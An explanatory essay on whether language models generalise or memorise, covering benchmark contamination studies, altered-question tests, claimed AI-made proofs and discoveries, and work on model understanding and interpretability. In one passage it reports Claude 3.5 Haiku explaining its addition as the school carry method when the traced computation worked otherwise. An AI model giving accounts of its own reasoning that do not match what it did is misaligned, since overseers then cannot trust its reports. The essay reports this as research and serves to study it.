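Claude Fable 5.2 is the best current example for people who argue that skills transfer between domains. The general language model scored 64.9% on the simulated robot test RoboDojo, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the model has become much better at controlling robots "even on tasks it has never explicitly been trained to do". But "explicitly" leaves open how much related training it had, for example in reading images, reasoning about space or writing code that controls machines. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the gain is transfer without comparing Fable 5.2 with an otherwise identical model that lacked this training.

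In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at the Wharton School, gave the same model unrelated challenges. One was to turn a small keyboard with coloured lights into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to set the lights and wrote six games. The combination is new and impressive, but models practise both reading code and writing games a great deal. Mollick considers the model's ability broad but "jagged", and well behind people's in some areas.

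The controlled experiments suggest that models gain broad abilities mainly from broad training. Training on code improved other abilities by a few percent and coding twelvefold. Maths training helped most in fields that pretraining had already covered well, and robot policies almost never succeeded at tasks withheld from their training. Developers also build training tasks in many separate fields, which they would have little reason to do if training on maths were enough to improve performance in the others.

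Transfer does occur, and it may matter more than these results show. The experiments used small or old models, and larger ones may transfer more between fields. Even a gain of a few percent matters if each of a hundred kinds of training produces one. This is close to Amodei's view that general ability follows from training on enough varied skills. On that view, though, transfer depends on broad training and can't replace it. If so, a model's record in mathematics is a poor guide to when it will be able to do work that nobody has yet built a training task for.

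## Testing whether a model remembers or works out the answer

A high test score is evidence of an ability only if the model didn't already have the answers. This contamination can be accidental, because developers train on much of the web, where people post test questions along with solutions, study notes and discussions. Questions modelled on a well-known test also end up in fine-tuning data, and a company that wants a better ranking could add the test itself.

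Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, deliberately trained small and mid-sized models on test questions. From each of five tests, they put 50 questions with their answers into the training data and held back 950. They trained several copies of each model, each under more pressure than the last to predict the training text confidently. More pressure raised scores on the questions in the training data, by nearly 40 points in the most extreme case. It hardly changed scores on the held-back questions, so memorising test questions did little to help the models answer similar ones.

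How much this distorts the total depends on *c*, the share of questions that leaked:

$$S = c\,a_{\text{leaked}} + (1-c)\,a_{\text{new}}$$

Here *S* is the score on the whole test, and the two *a* terms are the model's accuracy on leaked and new questions. If 14% of the questions leaked, and the model gets 95% of those and 70% of the others right, it scores 73.5%, which is 3.5 points above its accuracy on new questions. A leak of that size could reverse the ranking of two similar models but couldn't move a weak model to first place.

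### Searching for the questions

Suppose a test includes this problem: "A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 45 rolls. How many are left?" The answer is 72 − 45 = 27. A developer can search the training data for runs of words from the question and delete the matches. This filtering sometimes fails. Brown and colleagues reported that a bug left some test material in GPT-3's training data, and that retraining the model would have cost too much.

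Outsiders can rarely search a company's training data, so they search the web for the test questions instead. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, did this for 513 questions from MMLU, the set of exam questions in 57 subjects that Hoffmann's group used to test Chinchilla. They flagged the 13.8% of questions for which the search results contained both the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. Philosophy had the highest rate, 66.7%, but this was only six of nine questions.

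A match shows that a model could have trained on the question, but not that it did or that it needed to in order to answer correctly. Finding no match is only weak evidence that the model never saw the question, because this kind of search misses translations and paraphrases. The paper also estimates that contamination adds about four points to MMLU scores. The researchers did not measure this effect, but calculated it by multiplying the accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4.

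They also tested six models directly by hiding one of the wrong options in a question and asking the model to restore it. On average, the models reproduced the exact wording 14.2% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that they had seen those questions, since a wrong option is usually hard to guess word for word (though if the other options are 2, 4 and 8, a model might well guess 16). The paper's headline figure, that 72.5% of questions show signs of memorisation, is much weaker evidence because it includes partial matches and single missing words, which a model can often work out from the rest of the sentence.

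### Rewording the question

The baker problem could also read: "From six trays of a dozen rolls, a baker has sold 45. How many rolls remain?" The answer is still 27. If a model gets the original right but this version wrong, it was relying on the wording. Even if it gets both right, it may have memorised the answer, because models can recall facts from a paraphrase.

Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions in two ways, first by paraphrasing them and then by replacing names with descriptions, so that a question about Napoleon might mention the emperor who lost at Waterloo. The six models tested averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the versions with descriptions. Qwen3-235B, which did best on the originals, fell from 83.3% to 68.8% when descriptions replaced the names.

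Memorisation is only one possible reason for the drop. In the indirect version, the model first has to work out who the emperor is. GPT-4o may also have made some questions vaguer or changed their correct answers when paraphrasing them. Its own score rose by nearly nine points on these paraphrases.

Some of the measurements look faulty too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.2% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, although its developer had reported about 91% on MMLU. Reddy M and Karmakar's program probably misread the model's answers, though they attribute the low score to an unusual form of memorisation. Their breakdown by subject also gives a different average for the original questions, 66.0%, which would make the drop 11.5 points instead of 7. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them, so at best the experiment shows that those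 older models depended moderately on wording.

### New numbers and new questions

Suppose the baker instead fills 7 trays with 14 rolls each and sells 58, leaving 40. A model that still answers 27 is reciting the original answer. A model that has stored the pattern "multiply, then subtract" will pass, but it may fail on a problem with a different structure. Adding "Five of the rolls are slightly smaller than the rest" helps a little more in distinguishing a stored pattern from reasoning. The answer is still 40, and a model that says 35 has subtracted the irrelevant 5, using every number it was given.

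In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models scored lower on the new versions. GPT-4o lost less than a point, while some small open models lost several. Adding irrelevant remarks to the problems lowered scores much more, by up to 65%. Even o1-preview, OpenAI's reasoning model from that autumn, lost 17.5 points.

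Contamination could explain part of the drop with new numbers, but so could harder arithmetic, since 7 × 14 is a little harder than 6 × 12. Contamination doesn't explain the effect of the irrelevant remarks well, because the models had to deal with new text in either case. They had probably learned a general rule that every number in a school problem matters, which is nearly always true but was wrong for this test.

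Testers can avoid using leaked problems by writing new ones. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, had people write GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from AI. They tried to match the difficulty of the original, for example in the number of steps. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems (an early version of the paper said 13), but the best models scored about the same on both sets. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops. This suggests that memorisation caused part of the drop, because differences in difficulty alone would not produce that pattern.

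When a model does equally well on old and new questions, its score on the old ones probably wasn't inflated. But the model may still depend on having practised thousands of problems of the same type as the new questions.

### Changing the rules

To test for that dependence, researchers can keep the task and change a rule that the training data almost always follow. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and "10" means nine. If the baker's numbers are in base 9, "14" means 13 and "58" means 53. Seven trays then hold 91 rolls, and subtracting 53 leaves 38, which is written as 42 in base 9. A model that answers 40 has calculated in base 10 instead.

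In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues tested language models on eleven familiar tasks and on altered versions of them. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10 but made many more mistakes in base 9. The researchers checked that it understood the altered rule, for instance by asking it to count in base 9, so misunderstanding the instructions wasn't the main problem. Models still usually did better than chance on the altered tasks, which suggests they had learned part of a general method.

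When a model does worse at sums in base 9 than in base 10, the drop shows that its skill is tied to familiar conditions, so a score under those conditions overstates how widely the model can apply it. The drop doesn't show that the model had memorised the individual sums, since people who grew up with base 10 also make more mistakes in base 9.

Later models have done better on altered tests, but they still do worse when the material is unfamiliar. McCoy and colleagues asked models to decode a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. The rule is the same whatever the message says, but in 2023 GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages that were likely sentences and only 13% of those that were unlikely. For o1-preview a year later, the figures were 92% and 47%. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Huang and colleagues changed hard competition problems so that the original method no longer worked.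 OpenAI's o1-mini scored 16.5 points lower on the changed problems, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 12.9 points lower. Huang and colleagues noticed that models sometimes applied the old method without checking whether it still worked.

School problems are now too easy to show differences between the leading models, so researchers need harder questions that no model has trained on. Competitions supply new ones every year. At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 serve the same purpose.

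### Measuring memorisation itself

Instead of comparing two test scores, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, looked at how abruptly a model fails as its input gets worse. They damaged each programming problem slightly, in ways a person would ignore, and then a little more at each level. If $m_j$ is the model's average score at level *j*, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_j\,(m_j - m_{j+1})$$

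A model that scores 0.90, 0.88, 0.30 and 0.28 at successive levels has a sensitivity of 0.58, the drop from 0.88 to 0.30. One that scores 0.90, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.45 has a sensitivity of 0.15. Scores should fall suddenly if the model memorised the answer and the input no longer matches the stored text, but gradually if it uses a general method.

Djiré and colleagues tested eight open code models on 19 benchmarks. StarCoder scored 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems included in StarCoder's training data, so the measure was high where exposure was certain. Two benchmarks that researchers often suspect of contamination scored low. Defects4J, a collection of real software bugs, scored between 0.2 and 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other program repair benchmarks. CVEFixes, which contains security vulnerabilities, scored below 0.1.

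The researchers conclude that models may be generalising from these two benchmarks. But a model that does badly on the undamaged problem also has low sensitivity, because its score can't fall much further. High sensitivity is also ambiguous. Djiré and colleagues acknowledge that it can come from a gap in the model's knowledge that makes it fail on anything slightly different.

Counting the passages that a model reproduces word for word, as Chen and colleagues did, can overstate memorisation. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, give the example of a text that begins "The murder was committed by" and continues "John Doe". A model may produce the name because it is a common placeholder, even if it never stored that sentence. They therefore count a continuation *s* of an opening *p* as memorised only if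 it passes two tests:

$$P(s\mid p) > m \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

The researcher chooses the thresholds *m* and *n*. $P(s)$ is the average probability of the continuation after openings drawn at random from the training data. If a model gives "John Doe" a probability of 20% after this opening and 0.1% after a random one, the ratio is 200. For a name that occurs in a single document, the probabilities might be 20% and 0.0001%. The ratio would then be 200,000, which would show that the name is strongly associated with that opening.

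To check their measure, a ratio that takes much less computation than retraining, Tiwari and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text and then retrained it 50 times, each time leaving out one passage. The drop in a passage's probability when it was left out correlated at 0.71 with the ratio. They then applied the measure to the largest Llama and OPT models they studied. Between 55% and 90% of the passages that earlier methods would have classified as memorised had continuations that were common anyway. Even in a collection where every passage occurs only once in the training data, about 40% had such continuations.

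Many published figures for memorised text are therefore probably too high. But the finding is of little use for judging reasoning, because the model has also stored "John Doe", just not as part of one particular sentence. An output that matches nothing in the training data can also come from storage. Pham found that image generators trained on slightly more data than they could memorise sometimes produced the same new picture repeatedly. He classes these pictures as neither copies nor generalisation, because the model has in effect stored something that was never in its data.

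### Problems without a known answer

Unsolved problems give the best protection against contamination, because there is no solution to leak into the training data. Failing to solve one doesn't show whether a model relies on memorisation, since experts have failed too, but a correct solution is evidence that the model worked out the answer.

Testing a model on open problems works only if nobody has already solved them. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the solutions were already in the literature. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. A month later, the company Harmonic said its system Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124 without human help. According to 聯合新聞網's *AI首次獨立破解30年數學懸案！* (2025), Bloom was impressed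 that it had worked alone, but noted that the proof was short and fairly easy and might have been in the training data.

The results of November 2026 are much harder to explain this way. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Mathematicians know fast ways to calculate determinants of large tables, but the proofs establish that any method of calculating permanents using additions and multiplications takes a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

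NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof. OpenAI's proof followed about six hours later and took a partly different approach, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. If both models had repeated one unpublished proof from their training data, the two proofs should look more alike. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that many of the new results in the field share a mathematical framework based on the geometry of tensors, which are tables of numbers with any number of dimensions. Using one framework on several open problems suggests a general method rather than a collection of remembered answers.

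Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he developed with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. At 17 million lines, it is probably longer than all the Lean code that people have written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Within a day, separate checking programs confirmed that the proof is valid and that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

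One human manuscript could in principle have leaked. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft proof of about 900 pages without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the draft is unfinished and takes a different route, so copying it wouldn't have produced Alpöge's proof.

These proofs show that models can return answers that weren't in their training data, but not that the models did so without human ideas. Alpöge says, in an account Mowshowitz quotes, that he chose to combine two ideas from a simpler problem and pointed Claude to the right setting. The argument also derives from an older one by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, which settles a counterpart of the hypothesis in another branch of mathematics. After Alpöge's guidance, Claude made dozens of advances he hadn't foreseen,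 some in mathematics he hadn't fully mastered.

It is also unclear how much of the work was recombination. In October, an OpenAI model had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that this earlier proof used many things people had "toyed with" but never managed to put together. Human mathematicians often work this way too. Combining known ideas in a new and correct order is generalisation by any of the tests above, since no stored text contains the combination.

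However, announced solutions don't show how often a model succeeds, because companies seldom list the problems their models fail on. In mathematics, a model can also try many steps and keep those that a checker accepts, so a proof could come from long search as much as from insight. Neither point suggests that the model copied the solution, but both make it harder to predict how the same model would do on a new problem in a field without a checker.

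### The disputed enzyme

Prior exposure is much harder to rule out in a case from biology. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reported that Claude had made a discovery with "only high-level direction" from the company's scientists. The task was to search a huge database of DNA sequences for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 agents searched for 21 hours and collected 3,500 candidates, which Anthropic narrowed down to 20. Beside the gene for one unusual enzyme, an agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern like the one in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool, but nobody yet knew what the new system did.

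Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work described "essentially the same finding". He had put drafts of his dissertation and other material about these systems into his private Claude account. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he couldn't prove it. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says that information about the work may have reached the model's training data, or that people may have guided the search more than Anthropic's description suggests. He finds the second explanation more plausible.

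According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. That doesn't show that the material reached the training data. The discovery could also have been independent, since anyone with the database could search the DNA sequences, and research groups often reach the same result separately. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular bioscientist at the University of Texas at Austin, also points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. They could have contributed a good deal of knowledge to the result by choosing what to search for and which candidates to keep.

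The dispute is hard to settle partly because a small hint would have been enough. Picking one enzyme out of 3,500 takes about 12 bits of information, less than a birth date takes in Allen-Zhu and Li's data. A passing remark about the right family of enzymes could have supplied that much, but not 17 million lines of checked proof. The usual controls don't help either, because outsiders can't search private conversations for such a hint, and nobody can reword a discovery or change its numbers to see whether the model makes it again.

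Anthropic could search its training data for Mestre's material and publish the full record of instructions to the agents. It could also repeat the agents' search with a version of Claude trained before Mestre uploaded his drafts. If that version picked out the same system when given the same instructions, the drafts couldn't have been necessary. A failure wouldn't show that they were, because the older model might just be worse at biology.

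## What counts as understanding and what is found inside models

A model that proves a new theorem can't have copied the proof, but people still disagree about whether it understands the theorem. Often they mean different things by "understand".

On a behavioural account, a taxi driver understands a city if she can get from any address to any other, even when roads are closed. Similarly, a model understands a subject if it answers correctly across varied and unfamiliar cases, which tests with altered questions can check. Other people care about how the driver finds her way, and would say she understands the city because something in her head is arranged like the streets and she works out her routes from it. Still others require a link between words and the world, or even conscious experience. When the driver mentions the old bridge, she means a bridge she has crossed, and someone who had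 only read route descriptions would lack that link.

These accounts can disagree about the same system. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would behave perfectly but contain only a list. The list would be far too long to build, so broad success on new cases is still good evidence that a real system contains more than a list.

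### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program can never be enough for understanding, however good the results. He imagined himself locked in a room, knowing no Chinese. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows an English rule book that tells him which characters to write in reply, going only by their shapes. His answers look like a native speaker's. The argument runs as follows:

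1. The man does everything that a computer running the program would do.
2. He doesn't understand Chinese.
3. If running the program were enough for understanding Chinese, he would understand it.
4. Running the program is therefore not enough.

Searle argues that programs manipulate symbols by their shapes, and that shapes alone don't give symbols meaning. He grants that the answers are perfect, so no test score can refute his argument.

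The best-known reply is an objection to step 3. The man is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and he need not understand Chinese for the system to understand it, just as no single brain cell understands English. If anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the man, the rule book and the notes together. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, and that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand any Chinese.

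But one brain might then be running two systems. If you ask the man in English what the last question was about, he has no idea, but if you ask him in Chinese, he gives a detailed answer. The English speaker's introspection is therefore poor evidence about the other system. The scale of the computation may also mislead our intuitions about him. At one multiplication per second, a man working through a model with a trillion weights would need about 30,000 years per token. This reply shows that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow, but it gives no reason to think that the Chinese-speaking system understands anything.

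### The octopus on the cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a narrower claim in 2020, that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends by it, which usually concerns something outside language. A model trained only on form is given the expressions but not the intent, and they argue that it can't recover the intent from the expressions.

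In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus couldn't give useful help because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

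A chatbot can now give sensible advice about bears. But it has read far more than the octopus, which saw only two people's messages, and its reading includes advice about bears. The octopus may therefore fail as much for lack of data as for lack of contact with the world. The stronger objection is to the claim that meaning can't be recovered from form. What people write depends on how the world is, so a learner could, for example, work out much of a map from texts that mention travel times between cities.

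Such a map might still not be tied to the world, because its mirror image would fit all the same distances. Bender and Koller can argue that something outside the text has to settle which orientation is correct. That is a real limit for a learner that has only text, but people also talk sensibly about quarks and Napoleon without having encountered either. Leading models are now also trained on images and on whether the programs they write run, so the text-only premise no longer applies to them.

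### An account made for machines

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) proposes an account of understanding that could apply to a machine whether or not it has experiences. A system understands a property of a subject if it contains a model of the subject that is accurate enough for its purpose and tracks the property without memorising it. Fixed rules must connect the model to the subject, as a key does for a map. The system must also be able to derive the property from the model, at least approximately. Understanding comes in degrees. Kepler understood planetary orbits better than an astronomer who only had tables of positions, and Newton understood them better than Kepler.

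To separate understanding from memorising, Freeborn uses description length. If *D* is the data and *H* a proposed rule, the rule captures something only if

$$L(H) + L(D\mid H) < L(D)$$

where *L* is a length in bits. In other words, stating the rule and then whatever it leaves unexplained must take less space than listing the data. Compression isn't sufficient, because a rule can also compress accidents of one sample. So Freeborn adds a robustness test: predictions should stay about the same when irrelevant features change.

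Freeborn's clearest example is addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 110 + 5 = 2. There are 12,769 possible sums, and listing the answers takes about 87,000 bits, while the rule fits on one line. He trained a small network on 60% of the sums. It soon got those right but kept getting the others wrong for a long time. Then its accuracy on the others jumped to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Afterwards, the network's scores for possible answers formed regular waves that depended on the sum of the two numbers. An earlier analysis of this task had found a network that adds by rotation, like turning a clock hand by the first number and then by the second.

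Freeborn doesn't expect most networks to do so well. His Fractured Understanding Hypothesis is that they track real patterns, but through a patchwork of local rules, often in terms that people wouldn't choose. Once a patchwork predicts well enough, replacing it would do little to reduce the loss. In the clock example, weight decay added pressure towards a simpler solution.

Searle would say that all this leaves out meaning, and Freeborn calls his own account deliberately thin. He leaves language models for later because they raise two separate questions: whether they understand language, and whether that gives them any understanding of the world. The advantage of his account is that researchers can use it to decide what to look for inside a model.

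### Reading and changing a model's activations

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. To find out whether the activations contain some quantity, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that tries to predict the quantity from them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, only multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2023 that linear probes could read the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Llama 2 models, which had trained on text.

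A successful probe shows that a model's internal activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A powerful probe may also compute much of the answer itself, so researchers train the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds in its activations, researchers change the activations so that the probe reads a different value, let the model finish its calculation, and check whether the output changes accordingly. For example, if they altered the stored location of a city and the model then gave distances that fit the new location, that would be good evidence that the model had been using the stored location.

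### A board that the model never saw

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used both methods on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on discs all over the board, some of which may have changed colour several times.

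Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written only as a list of squares. The model was given no rules or picture of the board, and nothing in its input indicated that C4 is next to B4. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. The researchers then chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it from the training data, and trained the model again. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

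A rough calculation also counts against memorisation. A network of this design has about 25 million weights and can hold about 90 million bits, at 3.6 bits per weight. Storing 20 million games of up to 60 moves would take over a billion bits, even at one bit per move.

Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong when reading the board. A probe with an extra layer got only 1.7% wrong at best, and the same probe on an untrained network got about 26% wrong. The linear probes failed partly because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) studied the same model and, as Freeborn recounts, found that linear probes work well when they classify discs as "mine" or "theirs" instead. The player to move changes every turn, so a black disc is "mine" at one move and "theirs" at the next.

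For the intervention, Li and colleagues picked a square, say one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations *x* until the probe reported a board *B*′ with a black disc there:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

This is gradient descent again, but it changes the activations instead of the weights. *p*(*x*) is the probe's reading, the loss measures how far that reading is from *B*′, and *α* sets the step size. The list of moves in the input stayed the same. If the model used the board, its predictions should now be the legal moves on *B*′.

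After the intervention, the model's predicted moves were nearly always legal on the altered board. Its predictions differed from the set of legal moves by 0.12 moves on average, counting both wrong and missing moves, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The intervention worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, reducing the difference from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have learned the right moves for those boards from its training games. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

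Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested instead what an Othello model learns easily after pretraining. They gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the model on 100 labelled games. If the model organises games by board position, it should give the same label to two games that reach the same position by different moves. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a pretrained transformer scored 0.70 and an untrained one 0.71. The pretrained model also tended to treat different boards as the same when they allowed the same next moves, as if it kept only the information about the board that its task required.

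In the same paper, however, pretraining helped when the researchers fine-tuned the models to judge whether black or white had more discs. The pretrained transformer was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without pretraining. Pretraining had taught the model a good deal about the board that it could use for a new question, even though the labelling test barely detected it.

### A sum, and the model's account of it

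In March 2025, Anthropic researchers studied a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by building a simplified copy with parts that are easier to interpret. They used the copy to trace how the model adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum, and another works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. The estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, and the last digit is 5, so the answer must be 95.

When asked how it had got 95, Claude said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, then added the tens, as taught in school. No part of the traced calculation worked that way. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, while training that rewarded right answers led it to develop its own way of adding. The notes and explanations that models write, such as GPT-6 Astra's symbolic shorthand for games, may therefore omit or misdescribe the underlying calculation.

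A model that explains its method wrongly may still understand addition, just as people can catch a ball without being able to say how they do it. The test is whether the method works on new sums. The parts for adding a 6 and a 9 also became active in different kinds of text, for instance when the model had to predict a journal's year from its volume number, so they look like a reusable piece of arithmetic. Other researchers, whose work Freeborn describes, found that language models do sums with a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that together usually give the right answer. The Anthropic result fits that description too. Anthropic's method for studying the model gave the researchers a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

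### Orbits without gravity

The best case against models that merely predict well comes from astronomy. Vafa and colleagues trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On solar systems it hadn't trained on, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which in Newton's law depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

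$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

If the model had learned Newtonian mechanics in pretraining, it should have needed little extra data for this, but its predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described those predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. The program produced five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), so the force did not depend on distance. The same procedure found Newton's law every time when the researchers applied it to a simple predictor that had the true masses and positions.

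Nobody could work out the force on a planet from its positions alone, because a light planet and a heavier one follow almost the same path around a star. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Only the distance then varied within a system, and the model still failed.

But predicting positions doesn't require forces. Kepler predicted the positions of planets using ellipses, decades before Newton's theory of gravity. A model could represent the geometry of orbits well without representing gravity, and it would fail the force test.

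Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that this model also represented positions poorly. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, so at the start of training, neighbouring bins were as unrelated as any other two tokens. Even after training, the best linear estimate of a bin's position explained only 86% of the variation. A model can't find the law without calculating distances, which requires accurate positions.

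Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with ordinary numbers and added noise to the training sequences so that the model would cope with its own small errors. It then learned to fit ellipses. When they also restricted it to the last few positions, it developed a representation of forces. Newton's laws explain why this helps, since over a short time step Δ*t* the next position follows from the last two:

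$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms extend the path in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the sun, whose mass is *M*. A model with a long record of the orbit can continue the curve, but one with only a few positions has to calculate how the sun bends the path.

This kind of network can find something like Newton's law. However, the researchers knew the law in advance and chose restrictions that suit it, which nobody could do with an unknown law. Freeborn makes a similar point with two networks trained on historical observations of Mars. One fitted curves to the planet's positions in the sky and learned nothing about the shape of its orbit. The other estimated how far the orbit departs from a circle at 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093, but largely because its designers had built in an elliptical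 orbit.

Vafa and colleagues also tried three general language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions from a solar system with 10 of the force values, and had to fill in the rest. The models weren't told that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor. These models could surely have stated Newton's law on request, but they didn't recognise that it applied.

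### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines this gap. A few exam questions can test a student's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give a wrong definition and write wrong haikus, while one who gives the right definition will usually write correct haikus. A correct definition is much weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a model that can go wrong in ways no person would. The researchers call this false appearance of understanding "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of legend.

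"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40% of the time at producing an example, and equally often at editing one. It was wrong about whether something was an example about 27% of the time, which the paper reports as 0.55 because it uses a scale where guessing scores 1.

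In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with the wrong word, and then agreed that the word didn't rhyme. The researchers also asked each model to judge examples it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, which reasons before answering, did so less than 2% of the time.

Some of these failures may have causes other than misunderstanding. Rhymes and syllables are hard for a model that works on tokens, even if it understands the concept. For the psychology questions, experts judged posts from an internet forum. A model that disagrees with them about a stranger's motives hasn't necessarily misunderstood the concept. The researchers argue that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, but they support this with examples, not scores from a human group.

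The models tested are also of GPT-4o's generation, so their failure rates can't be applied to models from late 2026. Wording still affects more recent models. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that framing a problem scientifically instead of formally changed the results of both GPT and Claude models, with a larger effect on Claude. This weakness is related, but the paper doesn't repeat the test on definitions.

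### When imitation requires understanding

Imitation is only a way of training, so a model that learned by it may still understand its subject, at least in Freeborn's sense. Ilya Sutskever has given the example of a detective novel that ends with the name of the murderer. To predict that name reliably in new novels, a model has to keep track of the clues. Researchers can check the same idea in Othello-GPT, which was trained only to continue lists of moves and developed an internal representation of the board.

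Imitation doesn't always require a model to represent whatever produced the data. A small model that copied ChatGPT's style could satisfy many raters without having the facts. Training favours such a representation only where simpler tricks predict worse, and in the orbit study simpler tricks were enough.

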